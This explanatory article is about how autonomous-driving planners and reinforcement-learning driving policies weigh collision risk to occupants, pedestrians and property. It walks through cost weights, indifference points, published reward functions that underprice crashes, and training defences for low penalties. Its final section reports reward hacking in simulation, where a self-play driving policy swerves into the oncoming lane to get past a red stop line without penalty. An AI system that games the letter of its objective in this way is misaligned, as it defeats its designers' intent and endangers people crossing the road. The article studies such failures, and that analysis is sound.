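# Specification failures in autonomous driving: how learned systems trade off harm to occupants, pedestrians and property

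## How a self-driving system turns sensor data into choices about risk

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle in place of a human driver. Many times a second, it chooses a path for the next few seconds. Every possible path carries some chance of a crash, and the paths differ in whether the harm would fall on people inside the vehicle, people outside it, or the owners of cars, poles and gates along the road. How the risk is divided among these groups usually depends on a rule that engineers write or train to score paths, rather than on case-by-case decisions by the engineers.

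Two terms from machine learning describe how a system can divide risk badly without anyone intending it. A specification failure occurs when a system performs well on its written objective but poorly against what its designers or the public wanted. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets on the road. In what follows, the ego vehicle is the self-driving vehicle whose decisions are under discussion, and a third party is anyone outside it whom its driving can harm. A vulnerable road user is a person without a protective vehicle body, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

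### One scene in four steps

A self-driving car travelling at 40 km/h on a street with one lane each way comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. A car is parked at the opposite kerb, level with the cyclist, and another car is approaching from beyond it. The self-driving car has time to pass the cyclist before the oncoming car arrives, but not much.

The system first turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene, a step called perception. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a network that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data over time and outputs objects and their attributes. Such a network might output a cyclist, a stationary car and a moving car, each with a position and a speed. The perception system reports an object only when its confidence passes a set level, called the detection threshold. Objects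 below that threshold are left out of every later step.

Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a research planner with open code. Its neural network predicts a most likely path for each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. A cyclist will probably keep to her current path, but the spread also covers the possibility that she may swerve around a pothole.

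The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, then generates many candidate paths and computes for each the probability that the vehicle's outline will overlap another road user's. It scores the candidates, picks the one with the best score and starts again at the next time step. A controller converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) represent a path as a list of future positions and headings, and the vehicle carries out only the first of the resulting commands before the cycle repeats. Overtaking therefore involves many small decisions, and the system can abandon the manoeuvre halfway.

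### From separate modules to one network

Older systems kept these steps in separate programs. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that this design is easy to inspect but lets errors accumulate from one program to the next. An end-to-end network replaces the separate programs with a single trainable model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the controls themselves. Many such models still have recognisable stages for perception and planning, but training adjusts all the stages together against one objective. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI software at Tesla, wrote in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that the training signal flows from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

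Companies disagree about how much of the driving task to give to a single neural network. Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, but it rejects pure end-to-end designs because both engineers and outsiders struggle to see how they reach a decision. Its own system keeps explicit objects and road elements inside the network, and a separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Axios reports in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further towards a single network, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest head start. The choice of design affects how engineers can check the way a system weighs risks. If a planner has a written cost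 function, they can find the number that values a cyclist's safety against a delay, but in a single network that trade-off may sit in millions of parameters, and they can only learn it by watching what the network does.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

A policy is a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, so nobody has to write down what good driving is. Xu and colleagues note that recordings are costly, contain mediocre driving and include few dangerous events. They also note that a policy that drifts slightly from what the human drivers did reaches situations the recordings never covered, where its next error is likely to be larger. Rowe and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind does not fix this drift.

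In reinforcement learning, the policy observes a state at each step, acts and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Some systems instead minimise a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that use the open-source driving simulator CARLA and examined how their reward functions balance safety, comfort and efficiency. Xu and colleagues see a persistent problem with combining such aims, because designers compress them into one number and the policy then optimises that number.

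A system that learns by imitation still needs an objective, as Drew Bagnell of the driverless-truck company Aurora explains in *AI Alignment* (2024). Aurora's software proposes many behaviours and ranks them. It learns the ranking mainly from expert driving, by looking for the reward under which the experts' choices are the most probable. In the model Bagnell uses, a path's reward is in effect the logarithm of its probability, so whatever the experts did often scores well. If they habitually passed cyclists with 80 centimetres to spare, the learned reward would favour that gap. Elluswamy describes the same fact more hopefully. He says that cars face "mini-trolley problems" all the time, such as whether to steer around a puddle by briefly using an empty oncoming lane, and that a network trained on human driving picks up human values from it. This is a company's claim about its own product,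 and the values are those of the drivers in the data, who were themselves car occupants.

Current systems mix both methods. Waymo trains its driver partly in simulation, with "rewards or penalties" for its actions. Rowe and colleagues first train a teacher policy in a simplified simulated world, using a reward that is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other factors. They draw new weights at random for each simulated driver and give them to the policy as input, so one policy can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights. A second, image-based policy then learns by copying the teacher's paths, so the reward influences it only indirectly.

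### The price of a path

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a given party. Geisslinger and colleagues build a path's cost from risk, mobility (getting there quickly) and comfort. A general form, simpler than theirs, makes the weights visible:

cost of a path = Σ (weight × collision probability × harm), summed over all parties, + weight × delay + weight × discomfort

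Any party that the designers leave out has a weight of zero. An ego-only planner, for example, counts only the risk to the ego vehicle, so it gives everyone else a weight of zero.

Suppose the planner in the street scene can wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has passed, squeeze past close to her, or swing wide, which gives her room but has an even chance of scraping the parked car. The figures below are invented, with probabilities far above real ones to keep the arithmetic short. Hitting the cyclist counts as 1,000 units of harm, a head-on crash as 400 for the people in each car, and a scraped door as 5. All weights are 1.

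| Cost item | Wait | Squeeze past | Swing wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 | 0.003 × 1,000 = 3.0 | 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 |
| People in the ego vehicle | 0 | 0.00025 × 400 = 0.1 | 0.0005 × 400 = 0.2 |
| People in the oncoming car | 0 | 0.00025 × 400 = 0.1 | 0.0005 × 400 = 0.2 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Delay | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

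The planner waits. Now change one weight at a time and leave the street as it is.

| Change | Wait | Squeeze past | Swing wide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | Wait |
| Cyclist's weight halved | 2.35 | 1.8 | 3.35 | Squeeze past |
| Delay weight doubled | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | Squeeze past |
| Parked car's weight cut to 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.6 | Swing wide |

In the delay row, the cyclist's chance of being hit rises thirtyfold even though the weight on her safety is unchanged, because the planner adds delay and risk to the cyclist into the same total. Its choice changes when the delay weight passes about 1.45. The weight on property can also change the choice. If the delay weight is doubled and the parked car's weight is halved, swinging wide has the lowest total, 2.35. If the parked car keeps its full weight, the planner protects it by taking a path on which the cyclist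 is six times as likely to be hit. The weights at which the choice changes are called indifference points, and they can be computed for any objective whose terms are public.

### Three routes to an unintended trade-off

The table shows the effect of a wrong weight. This kind of error is hard to notice because engineers see the effects of a delay weight on every test drive but almost never see the effects of a collision weight.

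Leaving a term out has the same effect as giving it a zero weight, but the omission can be harder to find because there is no number to question. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude property damage from their harm estimate because they hold that personal injury must take priority. A scrape that hurts nobody therefore adds nothing to their risk term, although a separate sorting step in their planner still favours collision-free paths. Their choice is defensible and documented, but a reader could not tell from the formula alone whether the designers had excluded property damage on purpose or had never thought of parked cars.

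Both of these are specification failures because the planner correctly finds the path with the lowest total penalty, but the weights used to calculate it are wrong. In the remaining kind of failure, distributional shift, the weights are what the designers wanted but a probability estimate is wrong. Suppose the training data contained mostly adults on ordinary bicycles who held their line, and this cyclist is steering a loaded cargo bike. The true chance of hitting her while squeezing past is 0.003, but the system estimates 0.001. The calculated penalty for squeezing past is then 1.3, less than the penalty for waiting, so the planner passes her. Raising the cyclist's weight above about 2.2 would hide the error on this street, but the vehicle would then hang back needlessly wherever its estimates are sound.

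A second check on a planned path helps only if it does not repeat the mistake made in planning. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but according to its 2025 account, the network that generates the paths also supplies signals used to validate them. The published descriptions do not specify how far the network and the checking layer rely on the same interpretation of the scene. In all three kinds of failure, a witness on the pavement would see only that the car went too close. Distinguishing between them requires examining the system's objective, its logged estimates, or both.

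### Why zero risk is not on offer

A self-driving system cannot forbid every path that might hurt somebody, because every path carries some risk. Even the waiting path in the table does, since the cyclist may fall in front of the car. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a vehicle must accept some residual risk of collision or face what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which no movement counts as safe, so the machine stays still. Stopping in a traffic lane is also risky, because the driver behind may hit the car.

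Their planner uses a maximum acceptable risk that is above zero. It does not overtake a cyclist when that path exceeds the limit and staying behind does not. If every path exceeds the limit, it ignores mobility and comfort and minimises risk alone. They observe that public authorities already set such limits implicitly, as with urban speed limits, which accept some risk to keep traffic moving. A driverless vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip should reach a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. Some risk remains because other road users may have to get around the vehicle, and where it stops determines which ones.

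### Speed and distance on ordinary trips

Public discussion of these choices has relied heavily on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that an automated vehicle never faces that choice in that form. It makes a sequence of decisions from incomplete observations, using probabilities because the outcomes are unknown. She would rather people examined the objectives that engineers give it. The invented odds above illustrate her point, since 100,000 close passes would produce 300 collisions with cyclists and 100,000 wide ones would produce 50, even if none of those passes looked like an emergency beforehand.

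If risk is calculated as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, speed affects the harm term. Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from each party's change in velocity during a crash, which they calculate by multiplying the relative velocity by the other party's share of the combined mass. This assumes that the two move together after impact, which is crude for a glancing blow. If an 1,800 kg car travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist from behind while she rides at 15 km/h, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by about 24 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. If the car is travelling at 25 km/h, her change falls to 9.5 km/h. The car's occupants hardly feel the difference between the two speeds, so a planner that considers only their risk has almost no reason to slow down.

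In *Article 39*, a dossier on its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, Tesla asks regulators for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules. One exemption would let the software, which a human driver must watch at all times, exceed the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic. The supporting study examined 708 European samples in which the system was over the limit and found that it was at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases. This comparison with other vehicles does not measure how much the extra speed increases the risk to pedestrians beside the road.

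### What the companies disclose

Developers have become more open about how their systems are structured. Waymo has described its main networks, its checking layer and its "Critic", a model that rates driving for safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Tesla says that its network imitates good human driving and arrives at its path through "continuous probabilistic optimization". Motional describes a learned planner that generates paths and ranks them. Bagnell comes closest to addressing who gets hit, saying it is a fixed requirement that Aurora's truck does not avoid one expected collision by causing another.

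None of these accounts gives a weight, a harm estimate or a risk limit. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Lombrozo and Teller, 2014), a patent assigned to Google, describes weighing the information a manoeuvre would gain against its "risk costs". But patents don't establish which values a company's cars use either, because they show only what the company wanted to protect.

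Companies have commercial reasons and legal support for this secrecy. Waymo won a court case against California's motor vehicle department that let it keep parts of its permit application from a member of the public (The Next Web, 2022). Robohub describes interviews in which people at the companies treated safety knowledge as private and a competitive advantage, and notes that mandatory crash reports require little beyond the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was injured. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when a vehicle is safe enough, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has published the framework behind its decision. Such a framework explains how a company judged its vehicle ready, but not how much weight its planner gives to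 a cyclist's risk. For deployed vehicles, outsiders have to infer that weight from how the vehicles drive.

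## Published reward functions and the price they put on a collision

Academic researchers, unlike the companies, usually publish their reward functions. Readers can then work out how much collision risk a function allows in exchange for progress. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* for reinforcement-learning research, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They looked at 19 publications and studied ten in detail. Only one fully stated its reward, its discount factor (the weight given to later rewards), the events that end a drive and the length of a time step. They wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

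### Eight checks

The study proposes eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, and failing one of the last three is a warning. (The preprint, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), drew that line after the fourth.)

1. Unsafe reward shaping. Shaping means paying a policy for following hints about how to drive, in addition to paying it for results. One reward charges 0.01 points for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, and two more arguably did.
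2. Preference ordering. Most people would rather leave a car parked than have it drive halfway to its destination and crash, so the reward should give the parked car the higher score. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score.
3. Risk tolerance. The designer works out how likely a crash must be before staying parked scores better than setting off, then compares that figure with the risk people accept. All nine rewards accepted more crashes than the study's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.
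4. Learnable loopholes. A car that earns points for progress may learn to drive in circles and collect them repeatedly. The study found nothing so drastic in the driving papers. It did find a racing policy that hugged the middle of the track, at the expense of a better line, because its reward penalised distance from the centre.
5. Missing attributes. If a reward counts progress but ignores passenger comfort, violent braking costs nothing. All ten rewards lacked at least one of the attributes the researchers considered necessary, which include obeying the law and the effects on people outside the vehicle.
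6. Redundant attributes. Suppose one term penalises collisions and another penalises the ego vehicle's repair bill. Damage to the ego vehicle then counts twice, while a cyclist's injury counts once.
7. Trial-and-error design. A designer trains a policy, sees it dawdle at junctions, lowers the collision penalty and trains again. All eight research teams that described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error.
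8. Incomplete description. A paper that omits the time limit for a drive hides part of its objective, because the limit can determine how many points a waiting car loses.

Trial and error helps explain the other findings. These teams adjusted their reward weights until a policy learned to drive acceptably in one simulator, so they could set the collision penalty to whatever made training work without deciding how to weigh crashes against completed trips. Knox and colleagues also warn that weights tuned this way may suit one algorithm and one set of roads, with unknown effects elsewhere.

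Some forms of shaping leave the best policy unchanged, provided that the designer writes the shaping terms separately from the true objective. Eight of the ten rewards in the detailed group used shaping. None of those eight papers separated the shaping terms from the objective, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

To compare crashing with staying parked, Knox and colleagues added up the reward for three imaginary drives. The car crashes halfway in the first, never leaves in the second, and arrives safely in the third. Where a paper left room for interpretation, they assumed the car drove well until the crash.

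The reward function that accompanied the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point per metre of progress. In the study's interpretation, it subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It subtracts 2 points, 100,000 times as much, for driving fully onto the pavement. CIRL, a 2018 system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree or pole. But it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h makes up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in about 0.17 seconds. A reward function from 2020 subtracts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time.

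Two reward functions passed the comparison. Isele and colleagues (2018) wrote one for crossing junctions with a blocked view, and LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, uses the other.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

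The study's appendix gives −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which is the value at zero speed. The table uses the value at the study's assumed speed, because only that value fits the study's published result.

In all nine rewards, safe arrival scores higher than a crash, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits the points still to come. A wrong ordering therefore does not mean that a policy will crash on purpose, since the policy still has a reason to arrive safely when it can do so without losing anything. The low collision penalty matters when driving safely means losing time or distance, as it does when a car waits behind a cyclist.

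### Deriving the indifference point

Let S be the total reward for arriving safely, C the total for a drive that ends in a crash, and I the total for staying put. If the chance of a crash is q, the expected reward for setting off is (1 − q) × S + q × C. Setting this equal to I and solving for q gives the indifference point:

q* = (S − I) / (S − C)

The numerator is what the car gains by arriving instead of staying, and the denominator is what it loses by crashing instead of arriving. When the chance of a crash is below q*, setting off scores better than staying. Knox and colleagues write the same equation in terms of p, the chance of success, which equals 1 − q.

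For Isele and colleagues' junction reward, q* is (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5%. At that rate, a car makes about five safe crossings for every crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision every 110 metres. LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, with a q* of 3.8%, or one collision per 1.02 km.

The study estimates that a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still be acceptable under even the LeTS-Drive reward. The comparison is rough because the human figures count crashes that police recorded, whereas the simulated LeTS-Drive car averaged about 1.35 metres per second, a walking pace at which many bumps would never be reported to police. The simulated trips are also very short, and the same 16.5% chance of crashing on a 10 km trip would give a much longer distance per collision. The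 percentages are therefore more reliable than the distances, and a 16.5% chance of crashing would be terrible even on a 10 km trip.

The junction reward also shows why the eighth check matters. The formula subtracts 0.01 points per time step, so a car that never moves loses 1 point when the time limit is 20 seconds. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view, where the motionless car loses 3 points. If everything else stays the same, the indifference point rises to 3.8 / 10.9, or 35%. The collision penalty is still 10, but the accepted risk doubles because of the time limit, which does not appear in the reward formula.

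### The terminal rewards of an ethical planner

More recent work explicitly accounts for people outside the vehicle. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated planner with reinforcement learning. When a drive ends, the planner gains 25 points for arriving, loses 15 for leaving the road or hitting a vulnerable road user, and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle.

The paper does not state the indifference point for these four numbers, but it can be calculated from the equation above. If a planner can either stop, for 0 points, or carry on with probability q of hitting a pedestrian, carrying on is worth 25 × (1 − q) − 15 × q, or 25 − 40q. This is above zero until q reaches 25/40, so on the terminal rewards alone, carrying on scores higher than stopping whenever the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 62.5%. For another vehicle, the limit is 25/35, about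 71%.

The same numbers determine how the reward function weighs one harm against another. Hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road both score −15, compared with +25 for arriving, so the function does not favour steering onto an empty verge over hitting a person. Hitting a vehicle scores 35 points less than arriving, and hitting a pedestrian scores 40 less. An 8% chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore scores slightly better than a 10% chance of hitting a car (21.8 against 21.5).

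These figures do not predict how the planner drives, because they omit its reward terms for speed, progress and smoothness. A stationary car gets no reward for speed or progress, so including those two terms would raise the accepted risk above 62.5%. A separate risk term, which combines collision probability with estimated harm, pushes the accepted risk down. Training is meant to keep the total of this term under a limit. A multiplier on it rises when the planner exceeds the limit and falls when it does not, so the full penalty for a collision changes during training and does not appear in the reward table.

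This design therefore protects pedestrians mainly through the added cost term. For comparison, Li and Okhrin trained an ego-only version, in which the terminal rewards are almost the only thing that discourages hitting a pedestrian.

### What rewards from 2026 leave out

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026), from the truck maker TRATON and the Swedish university KTH, describes a policy that learns from recorded driving and then improves using a reward. The reward scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch receives −5 if the ego vehicle collides with any moving or stationary object in the recording, or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, and no later reward counts. The penalty is therefore the same for clipping a traffic cone, killing a pedestrian or putting a wheel 60 centimetres onto the grass.

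A crash loses more in future reward than in the 5-point penalty. Progress earns at most about one point per tenth of a second, so with the paper's discounting, driving perfectly forever is worth about 100 points. A crash loses those points and adds the penalty, for a total loss of about 105. Waiting 3.2 seconds loses about 27.5 points. If waiting removes the danger completely, carrying on scores better unless the chance of a crash exceeds about 26%. That figure is an upper limit because the reward also falls when the vehicle comes close to a collision. Training also keeps the policy near what human drivers did in the recordings, which limits how far it can exploit the small collision penalty.

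*CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, fine-tunes policies that have already learned by imitation. Its main reward subtracts at least 40 points for the first collision. The penalty rises with the ego vehicle's speed until it reaches 60 points at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), then stays constant. Hitting someone at 60 km/h therefore gets the same penalty as hitting them at 18 km/h, although it is far more likely to kill them. Running a red light or a stop sign subtracts 40 points. Full progress adds 8 points per tenth of a second, so three quarters of a second of it adds as many points as the largest collision penalty subtracts. A second reward, which covers only safety events, subtracts 5 points for a collision and 2 for running a red light or a stop sign.

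| Reward | Charge for hitting a pedestrian | Other events at the same charge | Effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Okhrin, terminal rewards | 15 | Leaving the road | None |
| Selim and colleagues | 5 | Any other collision; leaving the drivable area by over 0.5 m | None |
| Chen and colleagues, main reward | 40 to 60 | Any other collision at the same ego speed | Rises up to 18 km/h, then constant |

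Only one of these three reward functions penalizes hitting a person differently from hitting a car, and the difference is 5 points. None of them uses the other party's speed, so a head-on crash gets no larger penalty than running into the back of a slow car. They also don't estimate property damage. Selim and colleagues' reward gives the same penalty for scratching a barrier as for hitting a person, and Li and Okhrin list no separate penalty for hitting poles or gates.

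Three papers are a small sample of the field. Li and Okhrin estimate harm from mass and velocity in their risk cost but leave that estimate out of their reward, so a lack of suitable formulas does not explain the omissions. Researchers also have little reason to add such detail under the common measures of success. Delavari and colleagues list those used in CARLA research as success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score, and a plain collision rate counts hitting a bollard the same as hitting a child.

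### Two defences of a low collision price

One defence is that these rewards are research tools, written to compare learning algorithms in simulators, where no pedestrian is at risk. Knox and colleagues partly accept this. They exempt one of the ten papers they reviewed from real-world safety standards because its task was a racing game, and they say they do not mean to condemn the work. No published evidence shows that any of these rewards is used in a commercial vehicle.

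This defence depends on a clearer boundary between research and practice than there is. Selim and colleagues ran their policy on a full-scale autonomous truck, which followed and interacted with other vehicles on a snow-covered test track. They present the trials as qualitative evidence that the policy can run on a real vehicle, so the trials show little about its safety in traffic. But the trials do show that researchers can put a policy trained with a flat reward of −5 for any collision on a heavy vehicle without first revising that value.

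The other defence is that a policy crashes often early in training, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn that its best option is never to move. Suppose that an untrained policy crashes on half its trips, and that arriving is worth 25 points. Setting off beats staying still only if the crash penalty is below 25. Lowering the accepted crash risk to one in 10,000 would require a penalty of about 250,000, and the untrained policy would then score better by staying still.

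Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. They can also begin with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. On this view, the low penalty is a temporary training aid, and the true objective stays fixed however badly the learner drives. The suggestion is sensible, but they had not tested it and list a practical demonstration as future work.

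Selim and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both start with policies trained by imitation, but this helps less than one might hope. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated traffic scenarios, three well-known learned systems succeeded on only 16% to 20% of routes, and a hand-written planner succeeded on 88%. Not every failure is a collision, but even the hand-written planner failed far more often than once in 10,000. A realistic collision penalty applied from the start of training could therefore still freeze such policies. This justifies a small penalty early in training, but not keeping it small to the end or using the same reward to decide whether the finished policy is safe.

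### Why raising one penalty does not repair the others

The obvious fix is to make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian much larger. Li and Okhrin's terminal rewards show what happens if nothing else changes. Suppose the planner can pass a pedestrian with a 2% chance of hitting him, swerve with a 50% chance of hitting a car, or stop. As before, stopping is worth 0, and the example leaves out the other reward terms and the risk cost.

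| Penalties | Pass the pedestrian | Swerve towards the car | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 24.2 | 7.5 | 0 | Pass |
| Pedestrian penalty × 100 | −5.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Swerve |
| All three penalties × 100 | −5.5 | −487.5 | 0 | Stop |

With the larger pedestrian penalty, the planner takes a 50% chance of hitting a car to avoid a 2% chance of hitting a pedestrian, although it could have stopped. The penalty for harming the people in the car had always been too low, but the low pedestrian penalty had hidden this.

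The four terminal rewards form six pairs, each with its own exchange rate. Changing the pedestrian penalty alters only the three rates that involve pedestrians, so the planner would still accept a 71% chance of hitting a car in order to arrive. Multiplying all the penalties by 100 fixes the choice in the table, but hitting a pedestrian still carries the same penalty as leaving the road. On ice, with no room to stop, the planner would therefore choose a 2% chance of hitting someone over a 3% chance of sliding onto an empty verge.

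Some training methods also limit the effect of a larger collision penalty. Chen and colleagues restrict the signal from their safety reward to between −1 and 1, so raising the penalty beyond a certain size makes no difference. For their main reward, they take the difference between each candidate path's score and its group's average, then divide by the spread of the group's scores. A single very large collision penalty widens that spread, which shrinks the remaining differences, such as the one between a path that stays on the road and one that drifts off it.

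Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would set all the exchange rates together. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death, known as a statistical life, at $11.6 million. A collision with a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian would then cost $1.16 million before counting injuries, and a broken gate would cost what its owner pays to replace it. Speed and the type of victim would affect the price by changing the chance of death, so designers would not need a separate penalty for each.

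Other outcomes are harder to value. If a car is rewarded in proportion to distance covered, a taxi that always abandons its passenger halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its bookings and completes the rest. The researchers say they would much prefer the second for their own commutes. They knew of no self-driving system trained with a reward expressed in money.

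## Loopholes that driving policies and planners exploit in simulation

An indifference point is calculated from a formula, and a trained policy may seldom meet the situation it describes. In simulation, researchers can observe how a policy behaves in pursuit of reward. Some policies engage in reward hacking, earning reward in ways their designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers, including some that followed the literal wording of a task but missed its purpose. Knox and colleagues' loophole check found nothing drastic in driving research, but a later study from the University of Tartu in Estonia found a clear case at traffic lights.

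### Self-play on a map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies for a car they eventually want to run in Tartu. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles and learn by driving among each other, without recordings of human drivers. The policy receives road lines and the positions and speeds of nearby objects, not camera images. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and puts 32 vehicles, from bicycle-sized to bus-sized, into a 200-metre square of a map with 436 km of lanes. Pedestrians cross the road on fixed paths.

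| Event | Reward | Range of the coefficient C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | None |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × own speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | −C × (1 + 0.1 × own speed in m/s) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per tenth of a second | 0 to 0.01 |

Other small terms reward the car for staying near the lane centre, pointing along the lane and moving. Like Rowe and colleagues, the team draws most of the coefficients at random for each vehicle, so that careful and careless drivers share the road. In a crash at 36 km/h, a driver with a collision coefficient of 1 loses 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. A driver with a coefficient of 0.1 loses 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint, and keeps driving, because a collision ends the drive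 only if the coefficient is 0.5 or more.

Near the end of training, vehicles with a collision coefficient below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected from random pairing. The other vehicle's coefficient made little difference, so a careful simulated driver got little protection from its own high collision penalty. Its risk depended mostly on how low the penalty was for the vehicle it met.

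### Around the end of the stop line

The team tried to reproduce Gigaflow, a 2025 self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or road departures. For the tests, the team set the penalty coefficients to their maximum. The table compares the team's two network designs with Gigaflow on one set of CARLA routes. The driving score is out of 100, and the other columns are infraction rates.

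| Policy | Driving score | Red lights | Stop signs | Hitting vehicles | Hitting poles and other fixed parts of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 30 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Transformer | 29 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Gigaflow | 93 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations by hand. About 84% came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's rule. In training, a car loses points if its outline touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

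The remaining 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The policy went around the line by swerving into the oncoming lane, and entered the junction on red without being penalised. The red-light penalty is meant to protect people crossing, but this manoeuvre endangers them as much as an ordinary violation would and adds the risk of a head-on crash.

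The stop-sign violations occurred because the reward had no term for stopping, not because the policy found a loophole. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are far more common in the city, so the team chose not to penalise crossing either kind of line. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with anyone. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In 14%, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created danger.

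Gigaflow had almost no violations of either kind, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why, since they believe it models lights and their penalty much as they do. Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger and trained on the kind of map CARLA uses, and according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) it covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days. No experiment separates these differences, so the comparison doesn't show whether longer training would close the loophole or whether the Tartu policy resorts to it on unfamiliar roads. *Pictura* (2026) describes another simulator modelled on Gigaflow that also penalises crossing a stop line on red. Whether a policy can avoid that penalty by driving around the line depends on how far the line extends.

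Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would penalize the detour, but unless the simulator records when each car entered, it would also penalize cars that entered legally and are still clearing the junction. Most of the violations the researchers inspected involved cars in roughly that position.

### Pedestrians without a label

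The policy's inputs do not specify whether an object is a person or a vehicle, because the perception software on the team's real car does not distinguish the two. The policy can still infer this from the object's size and speed. The published reward terms also include no separate penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

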